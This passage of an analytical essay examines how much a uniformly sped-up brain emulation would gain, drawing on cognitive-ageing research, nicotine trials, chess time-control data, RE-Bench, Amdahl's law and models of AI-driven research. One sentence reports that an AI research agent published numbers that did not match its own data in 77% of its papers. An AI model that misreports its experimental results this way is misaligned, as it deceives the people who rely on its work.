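He calls one of them the limited time mechanism. If the early steps of a task use up most of the available time, the person has to rush or abandon the later ones. This matters mainly when the time limit is external, as in an exam.

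The other is the simultaneity mechanism. The results of early steps fade from memory, or newer information displaces them, before the person finishes the later steps, so the person never has all the pieces in mind at once. Allowing more time doesn't help, because the person works too slowly relative to how fast they forget. Salthouse cites research suggesting that people forget at very similar rates throughout adulthood, so he attributes the problem to slower work.

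A uniform speedup relieves the limited time mechanism if the deadline is in the outside world, but it leaves the simultaneity mechanism exactly as it was. Suppose that a step takes time *p* and the earlier result it needs lasts for time *m*. The step succeeds only if *p/m* is less than 1. A speedup of *s* divides both times by *s*, so the ratio stays the same:

*(p/s) ÷ (m/s) = p/m*

Some made-up numbers show the difference.

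| Thinker | Time for the next step | How long the earlier result lasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow person | 12 seconds | 10 seconds | Fails |
| Quick person | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | Succeeds |
| Slow person emulated at 1,000× | 12 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | Fails |

The emulation fails a thousand times sooner than the slow person. To succeed, it would need to work faster without also forgetting faster, which would require changing the brain's design.

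One exception, which Salthouse points out, is that information can go out of date while a slow thinker is still working on it. A fast emulation would have an advantage here, because at 1,000× a market price that changes every ten seconds would stay the same for almost three subjective hours.

It isn't certain that speed makes even ordinary people more intelligent. Much of Salthouse's evidence is that a large part of the link between age and test scores disappears once he adjusts for differences in speed. That would also happen if something else affected both speed and reasoning. Tsukahara (2025) argues that attention may do so. The study finds that inspection time, a measure of how briefly a person can see something and still identify it, is related to the ability to keep attention on a task. Someone whose attention wanders would look slow and also reason badly.

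### Speeding people up with nicotine

To test whether speed causes intelligence, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, used nicotine, given through the skin, to make people faster and then tested them again. The experiment was double-blind, with a placebo for comparison.

Schubert and colleagues measured speed with a task in which people memorise a short list and then judge whether a new item was on it. Nicotine shortened reaction times. It also brought forward the P3, a brain wave that appears roughly a third of a second after a person notices something relevant. Nicotine had no significant effect on intelligence test scores. They conclude that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence, and suggest that some structural feature of the brain affects both.

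Schubert and colleagues' conference summary, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports an experiment in which 47 people each took both nicotine and placebo. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 8% of the variation in reaction times, 12% in P3 timing and 5% in intelligence scores. The result for intelligence is not decisive, because its p-value of 0.078 was not far above the usual cut-off of 0.05 and an experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect.

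Other studies disagree about whether nicotine improves thinking. *Smoking and Raven IQ* reports higher scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of completing abstract patterns, in a session where people smoked. But people usually know whether they have just smoked, and may try harder if they expect it to help. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* found small to moderate benefits (effect sizes from 0.16 to 0.44) for fine movement, attention and some kinds of memory. In *Prompt but inefficient*, Vangkilde, Bundesen and Coull used an attention test that scores accuracy and does not reward quick reactions. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* reports that 24 non-smokers took the test and that nicotine made them faster but worse.

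A drug like nicotine is a poor substitute for speeding up an emulation. Nicotine speeds up some mental operations slightly, leaves others alone and alters attention, so it changes the relative timing of the brain's processes. That makes it a reasonable test of theories like Salthouse's. But even if nicotine had raised the scores a lot, the gain would not carry over to a uniform speedup, which would leave that timing unchanged.

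The argument that speed adds no ability is correct for a test with no time limit, and no experiment is needed to show it. When there is a deadline, a faster emulation has more time to think, and studies of time limits show how much the extra time helps.

### Reasoning tests with and without a clock

A tight time limit lowers test scores partly because people don't reach some of the questions. Gonthier, in *Potential Effects of Time Pressure on Intelligence Tests*, lists several other possible effects. People may switch to a different way of solving problems, become anxious or lose motivation, and time pressure may harm some people more than others.

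Just telling people to hurry can lower their test scores. Kornbrot gave a computerised version of the Raven's test with instructions that stressed speed, stressed accuracy or were neutral. The group told to be fast finished sooner but scored lower than both of the others. People with higher scores spent less time than others on the easy problems and more time on the hard ones, so their advantage was not simply that they did everything faster.

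Extra time also changes which abilities matter. *When are fluid intelligence and working memory isomorphic and when are they not?* (Chuderski, 2013) compared people's scores on reasoning tests with their working memory, the amount they can hold in mind at once. When the reasoning tests had tight time limits, the two were statistically almost identical. When people had plenty of time, working memory predicted only about a third of the differences in reasoning. The study suggests that people with plenty of time learn the abstract relations in the problems as they go, but hardly do so when rushed.

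Once people see that several parts of a pattern follow one rule, they can hold those parts in mind as a single chunk. This softens Salthouse's claim that more time cannot make up for a limited working memory. Running faster could help an emulation with an outside deadline in the same way, without any change to its memory.

These gains end once people have answered everything they can. In *Don't rush me!*, Hanson, Carvalho and Stewart had 137 people take both timed and untimed versions of the Watson-Glaser, a critical-thinking test that employers use. The average timed score was 0.06 higher than the average untimed score, on a scale where the standard deviation was 0.80. The researchers worked for Pearson, which publishes the test. Their result suggests that the normal time limit is loose enough not to affect scores. If so, a thousand times more time would add little or nothing.

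### Why long thinks in chess go with bad moves

Chess offers much better data than reasoning tests, because tournaments record how long each move took and strong programs can evaluate its quality. In these data, people appear to play worse when they think longer.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined more than 80,000 moves by chess players rated at least 2,500, which is grandmaster standard. Each player had at least two hours for the game. Moves that took less time were better on average, even after the researchers adjusted for how complex the position was and how clearly the best move stood out. They reached the same conclusion in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026).

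In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2025) estimates chess ratings from the quality of players' moves instead of their results. He found an extreme version of this pattern among strong amateurs with official ratings of 2,000 to 2,200. On moves that took them ten seconds or less, they played at a level of about 3,235, far above any human world champion. On moves that took 10 to 15 minutes, they played at 1,235, the level of a beginner or weak club player.

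Players move at once when the right move is obvious and think for a long time when they are in trouble, so these amateurs would not become superhuman by making every move in ten seconds. Sunde and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which players think longer about positions they find hard in some way that a computer's measure of difficulty misses.

The results differ when researchers look at how much time players had available. Sunde and colleagues found that greater time pressure went with worse moves, after accounting for the time spent on each move. In Regan's data, the same amateurs played at a level of only about 1,540 when they had three minutes or less left. This comparison is the relevant one for an emulation because a speedup changes the time available.

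### The value of a slower clock

Regan also compared how well people play whole games under different time limits. A common form of blitz chess gives each player about 5 minutes for the first 60 moves, a common form of rapid chess gives 25 minutes, and a standard tournament game gives 150. Compared with standard games, quality drops by 240 rating points in rapid and 575 in blitz, each with a margin of error of about 25 points. Each doubling of time therefore adds an average of about 140 points between blitz and rapid, but only about 90 between rapid and standard.

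| Time for 60 moves | Increase in time | Gain in quality | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 25 minutes | 5× | 335 points | 144 points |
| From 25 to 150 minutes | 6× | 240 points | 93 points |

These results apply directly to a fast emulation. At 30×, an emulated player would have 150 subjective minutes in a five-minute game, so it should play blitz at its normal tournament standard. A lead of 575 points corresponds to an expected score of about 96% against the biological original.

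The returns fall with each doubling of time but are still substantial at two and a half hours, though they may be lower near the top of that range. Regan's blog post *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) discusses chess master Greg Shahade's estimate that cutting standard time by 25% to 30% would lower performance by about 30 rating points, or roughly 60 to 70 points per doubling. Regan thinks the estimate is about right, but it isn't a measurement.

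A speedup of 1,000× in a standard game would add ten more doublings of thinking time. If each added 60 points, the total gain would be 600. If the first added 60 and each later one added a third less than the one before, the total would stay below 180 however many followed. The existing data are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Individual players can also differ from the average. In the tie-break of the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen had about a quarter of the usual time and played at an estimated level of 2,945, above his normal rating. But that figure comes from three games and has a margin of error of 190 points.

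Returns may fall partly because people already spend their time where it helps most. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied over 12 million games, using a chess program to measure how much a deep search improved on a shallow one in each position. Players thought longer in positions where the deep search helped more, and strong players did this more reliably than weak ones. Someone given extra time has usually spent the original time on the most important decisions, so the extra time goes to less important ones.

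### What the extra minutes fix

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) counted the blunders that top grandmasters made at different speeds, defining a blunder as a move that a program rated at least one and a half pawns worse than the best move. The same players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in standard games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. Six times as much time therefore prevented about a quarter of the blunders.

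Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that looking ahead is important in expert play. Gobet disagrees in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, arguing that if grandmasters depended mainly on search, cutting their time by a factor of six should have made their play much worse. He thinks they mostly recognise good moves from experience, which takes little time. He also objects that a count of blunders misses the small errors that decide many games at this level. Regan's method includes smaller errors, and the 240-point loss in rapid chess is substantial.

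Gobet recalls a comparison the psychologist Adriaan de Groot made between the world chess champion Max Euwe and a strong amateur. Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than the amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. This is one observation about one champion, but it shows how little a large speedup may achieve when the thinker lacks the right knowledge.

Chess players all play worse in blitz games, but their ranking doesn't change much. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that blitz performance, with less than 5% of normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings.

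Some chess experiments test how extra time affects the choice of a single move. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players up to five minutes per position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final move tended to be better for both experts and weaker players. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 92 players, most of them below master level. The players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and then four minutes to work out a final answer.

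| Type of position | Average expert rating of the quick move | Average expert rating of the considered move |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| Strategic | 2.41 | 2.75 |

The averages rose more in tactical positions, where a player can calculate concrete threats and replies, than in strategic ones, which depend more on long-term judgement. But Raab and colleagues found no significant effects when they analysed the differences between quick and considered moves, and conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones. In the earlier experiment they set out to repeat, with only 34 players, extra time helped experts and advanced players but not the strongest masters.

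Extra thinking time sometimes stops helping after a few seconds. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied chess positions with so few pieces left that computers have solved them completely, in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports that time made essentially no difference to the error rate unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. The position's difficulty mattered much more. A player who doesn't know how to win a particular ending will rarely work it out during the game.

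### A working day of research engineering

Chess players can start with a good guess, but researchers often have to spend hours learning about a problem before they can do anything useful. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured people's progress on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor or using small experiments to predict the best way to train a larger model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching a strong solution prepared in advance.

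In the study, 61 experts made 71 attempts, each lasting eight hours. Average scores were low after two hours and much higher after eight. By the end, 82% of the attempts had scored above zero, and 24% had matched or beaten the prepared solution. The experts scored little in the early hours, which they spent reading code and trying things out, but that work made their later progress possible. On work like this, people can achieve far more in eight hours than in two.

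*RE-Bench* also gives human scores for 32 hours, which are higher again, but these come from taking the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. If every attempt had the same 24% chance of matching the prepared solution, the best of four would match it 67% of the time, even though nobody spent more than eight hours on an attempt. The rise from 8 to 32 hours therefore measures the value of extra attempts. A single expert with 32 hours could have built on the first day's work or stayed stuck on a bad early idea.

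The experts' hours also included time when their programs were running. An emulation at 1,000× could read the code and plan the next experiment a thousand times faster, but the training run would take just as long.

### From hours to years

At 1,000×, an emulation with a one-week deadline has 19 subjective years. The chess curve ends at two and a half hours, and the curve for continuous *RE-Bench* attempts ends at eight hours. Both are still rising at those points, and neither shows where it would flatten.

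The curves probably understate what years of extra time could do, because they mostly measure how much people gain by thinking longer with the knowledge they already have. A chess player with 19 years before the next game would study, practise and come back with better intuition, which extra minutes on the clock improve less than any other part of chess skill. They might also change their methods. Salthouse notes that faster computers brought such large gains partly because programmers rewrote their software to use the extra speed. Someone with years to spare could check every step of an argument ten times, or follow up fifty unpromising ideas, which nobody has time to do in an afternoon.

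The curves could also overstate the value of long periods of thought. The people in these studies were rested, knew when they could stop and had ordinary lives to go back to. A uniformly sped-up emulation would still get tired and bored after the same number of subjective hours. Eight hours of good work suggest that a person can do another eight after a night's sleep, but they are very weak evidence of how well that person would work in their nineteenth year on the same problem.

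## Work that has to wait for the outside world

A scientist emulated at 1,000× could plan an experiment in seconds, but bacteria in a dish would still need all night to grow. To the emulation, that night would last more than a year. The time a fast mind saves on a project therefore depends mainly on how much of the project is waiting.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers faced this problem in the 1960s. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that joining many processors together would not keep making computers faster. For ten years, housekeeping such as organising data had made up about 40% of the instructions computers ran in ordinary use. This work seemed to be serial, meaning that extra processors could not share it. Amdahl calculated that housekeeping alone would limit the combined machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

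Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the argument became a formula known as Amdahl's law. Applied to a project, it is

*overall gain = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)*

Here *w* is the share of the original project's time spent waiting, and *s* is the speedup factor of the mind doing the rest. The formula assumes that thinking and waiting do not overlap. A faster mind speeds up every step of serial thinking, so only time that passes outside the mind limits the overall speedup.

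| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain at 10× | Gain at 1,000× | Gain at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 500× | 999× |

If a project takes a year at normal speed, 90% of it might be thinking and 10% waiting for the outside world. At 1,000×, the thinking takes about eight hours, but the waiting still takes 36.5 days. Going from 1,000× to 1,000,000× would save less than eight hours more. An emulation that kept running at 1,000× during the waits would experience them as a hundred years.

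Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people usually give a more powerful machine a bigger job rather than use it to do the same job sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors ran three physics problems in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to about 110 to 200 times, but the Sandia team got more than 1,000 by enlarging the problems to suit the machine.

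An emulation could spend the hundred subjective years of waiting thinking more about the project. It would not finish any sooner, but the result might be better. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI assistants, where the part that can't be sped up is human thinking about new problems. Fast emulations would remove that limit but would still have to wait for physical processes.

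### How much different kinds of work wait

The shares in this table are rough guesses, except for drug development, where they come from published timelines.

| Work | What it waits for | Share that waits | Gain at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Occasional look-ups and computer checks | 0.1% | 500× |
| Software design | Answers from users | 1% | 91× |
| Software development with testing | Test runs | 25% | 4× |
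| Negotiation | The other side's thinking | 50% | 2× |
| Laboratory chemistry | Reactions and deliveries | 60% | 1.7× |
| Developing a drug | Trials and regulators | 67% | 1.5× |
| Construction | Builders, deliveries and setting concrete | 80% | 1.2× |

Software has to be tested, and testing takes computer time. To an emulation running at 1,000× real time, a 3 GHz processor would seem to run at 3 MHz, about the speed of a home computer in the early 1980s. A ten-minute test would last about a week of subjective time.

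AI systems that do research already show something like this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents carry out computer-science projects from the first idea to a finished paper. The agents averaged between 4 and 13 hours per project and spent most of that on experiments, which included both writing code and waiting for it to run. A fast thinker has an obvious temptation to skimp on experiments, and the quickest agent reported numbers that did not match its own data in 77% of its papers. Speed can't be the whole explanation, though, because the second-quickest agent had the fewest mismatches, at 5%.

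Most of the time it takes to develop a drug comes after discovery. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives average times of 4.5 years for discovery, 1 year for preclinical tests, 6.5 years for trials in people and 1.5 years from submission to launch. If discovery were all thinking and the other stages were all waiting, a mind running 1,000 times faster would cut the total from 13.5 years to about 9. That estimate is generous because discovery includes a lot of laboratory work. Trials may also take longer now. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites 10.5 years from the first trial to approval, based on data from 2011 to 2020.

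Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme case. Scientists settled its genetic sequence two days after China shared the virus's genome, and the first volunteer received a dose 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Development, including trials and approval, took less than a year, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*. Designers working at 1,000× speed would have finished the sequence in three minutes, saving two days.

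In *Thinkism*, the writer Kevin Kelly gives that name to the belief that enough thought can solve problems like disease and ageing. He argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is more hopeful. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guesses that powerful AI could make biology advance at least ten times faster. But that AI would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner, run in millions of copies and work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so little of the tenfold gain may be due to speed. Amodei doubts that even this AI could do a century of biology in a year, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. The shortest possible project then lasts

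*number of rounds × time per round*

If a treatment needs five rounds of animal tests lasting three months each, it will take at least 15 months, however fast anyone thinks.

### The sealed room

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by Gwern Branwen, describes an extreme version of this problem: a sealed room, borrowed from *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes for every day outside. The door opens once per outside day, so the people inside spend a year unable to leave or send a message, with only what they brought. They need a year's food and someone who can treat them if they fall ill. A researcher also needs a library and every chemical the work might require. Nobody outside can point out mistakes, so Branwen expects people to lose months to approaches that don't work.

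A room where a year passes during one day outside would still have a few uses. A hedge fund might pay millions for a year of research overnight, because its rivals would then be a year behind. Merchants could age wine, and engineers could find out in about 27 years whether a clock would run for 10,000. But most work soon needs the outside world again. If Google's Android programmers went into the room, they would come out the next day with a year's worth of improvements, which other people would have to test, review and release at the usual pace. Computing in the room is rarely worthwhile either, because unless the calculation is serial, a company can usually rent 365 computers for a day instead of running one for a year.

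Branwen sees four differences between an emulation and someone in the room. The most useful is that the emulation has contact with the world, so it faces a slow connection instead of a delay of up to a year. A web page that takes one second to load would keep a mind running at 365× waiting for six subjective minutes. Keeping a copy of the library on fast hardware would avoid most of those delays, but it would not help with a week-long experiment, which would take seven subjective years.

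An emulation would also have much lower living costs than the room's occupant, because it could use the same power stations and factories as everyone else. This answers the objection about food and doctors, although someone still has to pay for the emulation's hardware.

A third difference is that an emulation can do things a person can't, such as copy itself or edit its own mind. These abilities could be very valuable, but they are not benefits of speed.

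Finally, an emulation does not age, so it would lose much less by waiting, but the experiment would still finish on the same day. Branwen's four differences explain why someone might accept a fast life as an emulation and refuse one in the room. They do not remove the limit set by Amdahl's law, which Branwen also applies to the room.

### Ways to use the wait or shorten it

An emulation can work on other projects while it waits. If each project alternates a subjective day of planning with an experiment that takes a day of real time, then at 1,000× the planning takes 86 seconds, and the emulation needs about a thousand projects to stay busy. This greatly increases its throughput, but each project still has to wait a day for every experiment. The emulation returns to each project after nearly three subjective years on the others and has to remember what it was doing. It also needs funding for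 a thousand experiments a day.

A simpler option is to pause the emulation during every wait. It would then experience the year-long project as 328 days of thought, with each result seeming to arrive as soon as it asked. This would spare it the loneliness of long delays, but the project would still take over a month of real time. The owner saves money only if someone else can use the hardware during the pause, and moving a petabyte or more of brain data to disk and back takes time. Pausing may therefore save money during a week-long experiment but not while a web page loads.

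Simulations could replace some experiments. Kelly expects people to run fast simulations of cells one day, but points out that they will have to check them against real cells, which grow at their own pace. This objection is strong in biology, where nobody knows all the rules to put into the simulation. It is weaker in circuit design, where engineers know the rules well and already test most ideas on computers. The simulation also has to be fast enough for the mind using it. An engineer running at 1,000× speed would wait six subjective weeks for a simulation that takes an hour, and making it a thousand times faster may be as hard as speeding up the emulation was.

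Better planning might reduce the number of experiments. The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI models choose machine learning experiments. Each model had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and could run only one experiment at a time. A separate AI agent wrote the code. In one version, Opus 5.0 had to think longer between experiments. It could not sit idle until it had produced 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) or the current experiment had ended.

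The model began to predict results in advance, set conditions for abandoning an experiment early and search the literature more widely. It reached the same scores with about 28% less computing time for experiments, but the total cost rose by 53%. The margin of error is wide enough that the true saving could be zero. If the saving is real and also applies to emulated people, a project that is 90% thinking would finish about 14 times faster at 1,000× speed, compared with about 10 times without the saving.

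A researcher who could confidently predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. So far, the models' error is about halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the minimum that random variation allows. Forecasts this accurate would let a researcher skip some experiments, but not those with surprising results.

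The last option is to redesign the project so that it spends less time waiting. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,023 doses that works, and each test takes a week. Testing the middle dose first and halving the range each time takes ten tests and ten weeks. Testing every dose at once takes one week but 1,023 tests. Testing 31 evenly spaced doses in the first week, then the 31 doses in the gap those results leave, takes two weeks and 62 tests. Sequential testing suits a chemist who is short of materials, but a fast emulation would often gain by paying for the extra tests.

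Much of the time saved on the COVID-19 vaccines came from a similar trade. Governments paid manufacturers to start production before the trials finished, and would have had to throw the doses away if the vaccines had failed. Regulators can also shorten trials by accepting earlier evidence. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* reports that drugs approved in the United States between 2015 and 2022 spent a median of 4.9 years in clinical development under the accelerated approval programme, compared with 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited programme. The two groups treat different diseases, so the programme may not account for the whole difference.

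Amodei adds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. More thought before a trial could shorten it if that thought produced a drug with a large effect. This is the most promising reply to the bottleneck argument, but it depends on centuries of thought leading to much better ideas, and nobody has evidence for that.

### Faster researchers, same computers

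In AI research, much of the waiting is for computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland considered what would happen if researchers sped up but their supply of computing did not. They imagined three companies that each use the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100s running for a year, but have very different amounts of time to decide how to use it.

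| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Average for a leading AI company | Mixed | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 subjective years in one calendar year. However, their computers seem 50 times slower to them.

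Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. If making researchers slower, fewer and less able slows progress that much, then making them faster, more numerous and more able should speed it up by a similar amount, unless human thinking speed is somehow special. On this reasoning, AutomatedCorp would progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

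Speed accounts for only part of this. Greenblatt estimates that having 50 times as many staff is worth about as much as making the staff three times faster, because large groups are hard to coordinate. Combined with the 50× speed, this gives roughly 160 times as much effective labour. If progress grows as a fixed power of labour, a 20-fold gain from 160 times the labour implies a 10-fold gain from the 50× speed alone. Greenblatt's lower figure implies a gain of about 6. Both are probably too high, since the calculation leaves out the researchers' greater ability. The 50× also includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which an emulation would get only if it didn't need rest.

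One reader objected that SlowCorp would do badly because today's methods don't suit its conditions. It has 625,000 H100s per employee and a week to use them, while those methods suit companies with far fewer chips per person and far more time. If AI companies had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, they would have found better ways to use the chips. SlowCorp might then lose less by being slow, and the argument would support a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

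Another objection in the discussion below *Slow corporations* is that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest models. Small experiments may not show what works at full scale, and researchers with more time to think would still have only a few large ones to learn from. Greenblatt replied that the researchers could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near its size. Greenblatt estimated that this would set them back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a lab moving 10 or 20 times faster would soon make up.

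Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used records of staff, wages and computing at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits research no matter how much thinking is done.

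The formula gives the growth in total research effort when thinking and computing have equal weight, and thinking increases a thousandfold while computing stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 2.58 | 330× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but about zero when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models.

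The 27 yearly observations cannot show which version is right, and the researchers had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The companies also varied in how many people they employed but not in how fast those people thought, so the effect of hiring a thousand researchers is a poor guide to what one researcher would do with a thousand years to plan the next experiment.

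## One fast mind or many copies

Suppose a company can afford a thousand years of emulated thought per calendar year. It could run one emulation at 1,000× speed or a thousand copies of it at ordinary speed. Both options supply the same total thinking time, and if cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, they also use the same amount of computing. They differ in how the work is divided and how much of it each mind remembers.

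A thousand copies would cost more than one mind running at 1,000×, because each copy needs its own memory. Grace counts memory separately from computing, with one memory for the fast mind and a thousand for the copies. The difference would be trivial under Hanson's estimates of those costs, but large on the machine in the LessWrong memo. Memory determines how many chips that machine needs, so five copies at 1× would take 100,000 chips, while one emulation at 5× would take 20,000, if it can reach that speed at all. New copies could share any memory that hadn't changed since they split, but they would share less as they learned different things. No current design for a whole human brain comes close to 1,000×, so for now the choice would exist only at much lower speeds.

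### Problems that do not divide

One fast worker can do the jobs of a slower team by taking them in turn. But a slower team often can't keep up with one fast worker, because a step that depends on an earlier result can't start until that result is ready, however many workers are free.

Suppose a project takes 1,000 years of thought, and a share *q* of it must happen in order. If the rest divides perfectly, a thousand copies at ordinary speed need

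*time = 1,000q + (1 − q) years*

The fast mind needs one year whatever the value of *q*.

| Share that must happen in order | One mind at 1,000× | 1,000 copies at 1× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 11 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 101 years |
| All of it | 1 year | 1,000 years |

Translating a thousand unrelated books belongs in the top row, and a proof in which each lemma depends on the one before belongs near the bottom. A lot of research combines both kinds of work. Fifty researchers trying to improve how robots recognise objects might each follow a separate line of experiments, choosing each experiment based on the last, and meet occasionally to move people to the most promising lines. Fifty copies could follow all the lines at once, but each line would still take just as long.

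The table leaves out the time that copies spend on each other. *The Novelty Bottleneck* compares its model of serial human thinking to Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the communication overhead with roughly the square of their number. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs. Suppose that all the work can be divided, but each member of a team loses one working day to every colleague over the course of the project. With 250 working days in a year, a team of *n* then takes

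*time = 1,000/n + n/250 years*

The best team has 500 members and takes four years, while all thousand copies would take five. In this example the shortest possible time grows with the square root of the project's size, so a project a hundred times larger would take its best team ten times as long. The same pattern appears in *The Novelty Bottleneck*.

Copies of one person would probably lose less time to coordination than strangers do, since they start with the same vocabulary, training and habits. That advantage fades as they learn different things. Hanson assumes that for a considerable time after the first ems appear, nobody will be able to merge copies that have diverged, so they would have to share knowledge by talking and writing. In a group of 1,000 copies, one that spent an hour a week on each colleague's work would need 999 hours a week.

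### Stepping on toes

Growth economists describe the waste in parallel research with a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a standard formula to AI research:

*rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)*

Here *R* is the amount of research, *A* is the level of technology and *δ* is a constant. The number *β* represents ideas getting harder to find. The exponent *λ*, called the stepping-on-toes parameter, lies between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 1, doubling the research doubles the rate of progress. A lower *λ* means that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling the research multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.68.

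The formula was not designed to compare speed with numbers, but it extends to that case easily. Speeding up a whole team by a factor of *s* makes everything it does happen *s* times sooner, without adding any parallel effort. So if the work never has to wait for the outside world, *n* researchers at speed *s* make progress in proportion to

*s × n^λ*

With a fixed budget of *n × s* = 1,000, a single mind at 1,000× progresses 1,000 times as fast as one ordinary researcher. At *λ* = 0.75, a thousand copies at normal speed progress 178 times as fast as that researcher, so the single mind is 5.6 times as fast as the copies. Under this formula, putting the whole budget into speed gives the fastest progress whenever *λ* is below 1.

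Estimates of *λ* vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) discusses a meta-analysis with an average estimate of about 0.2. This implies much stronger diminishing returns, which could mean that research is hard to do in parallel, though estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, Greenblatt guesses that 50 times as many staff would give about a threefold speedup, which implies a value of 0.28.

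| Value of *λ* | Progress with 1,000 copies | Advantage of one mind at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000× | None |
| 0.75 | 178× | 5.6× |
| 0.5 | 32× | 32× |
| 0.28 | 7× | About 140× |
| 0.2 | 4× | 250× |

None of these estimates comes from copying one person. When a field grows, it may have to recruit less able people, which lowers the measured value of *λ*. Copies would be equally able, so their *λ* could be higher, but they would also tend to have the same ideas, which would lower it. The formula is least reliable for very small groups, where a second researcher who catches the first one's mistakes might more than double the progress.

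It may also fail for very large groups. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research cannot keep gaining by the same proportion each time the number of researchers doubles. Technology may limit how many can usefully work at once, and it would have to improve to make room for more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that extra researchers will eventually add almost nothing, because some experiments must run one after another. A fast mind would avoid the crowding but would still have to wait for those experiments.

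Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five AI researchers to imagine replacing each employee of an AI company with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster, which it counted as 900 times as much cognitive labour. With *λ* at 0.75, the formula gives 385 times as much progress for this mixture, 900 times if the whole increase came from speed, and 164 times if it all came from copies. The researchers thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back, so the real gain would be smaller in each case.

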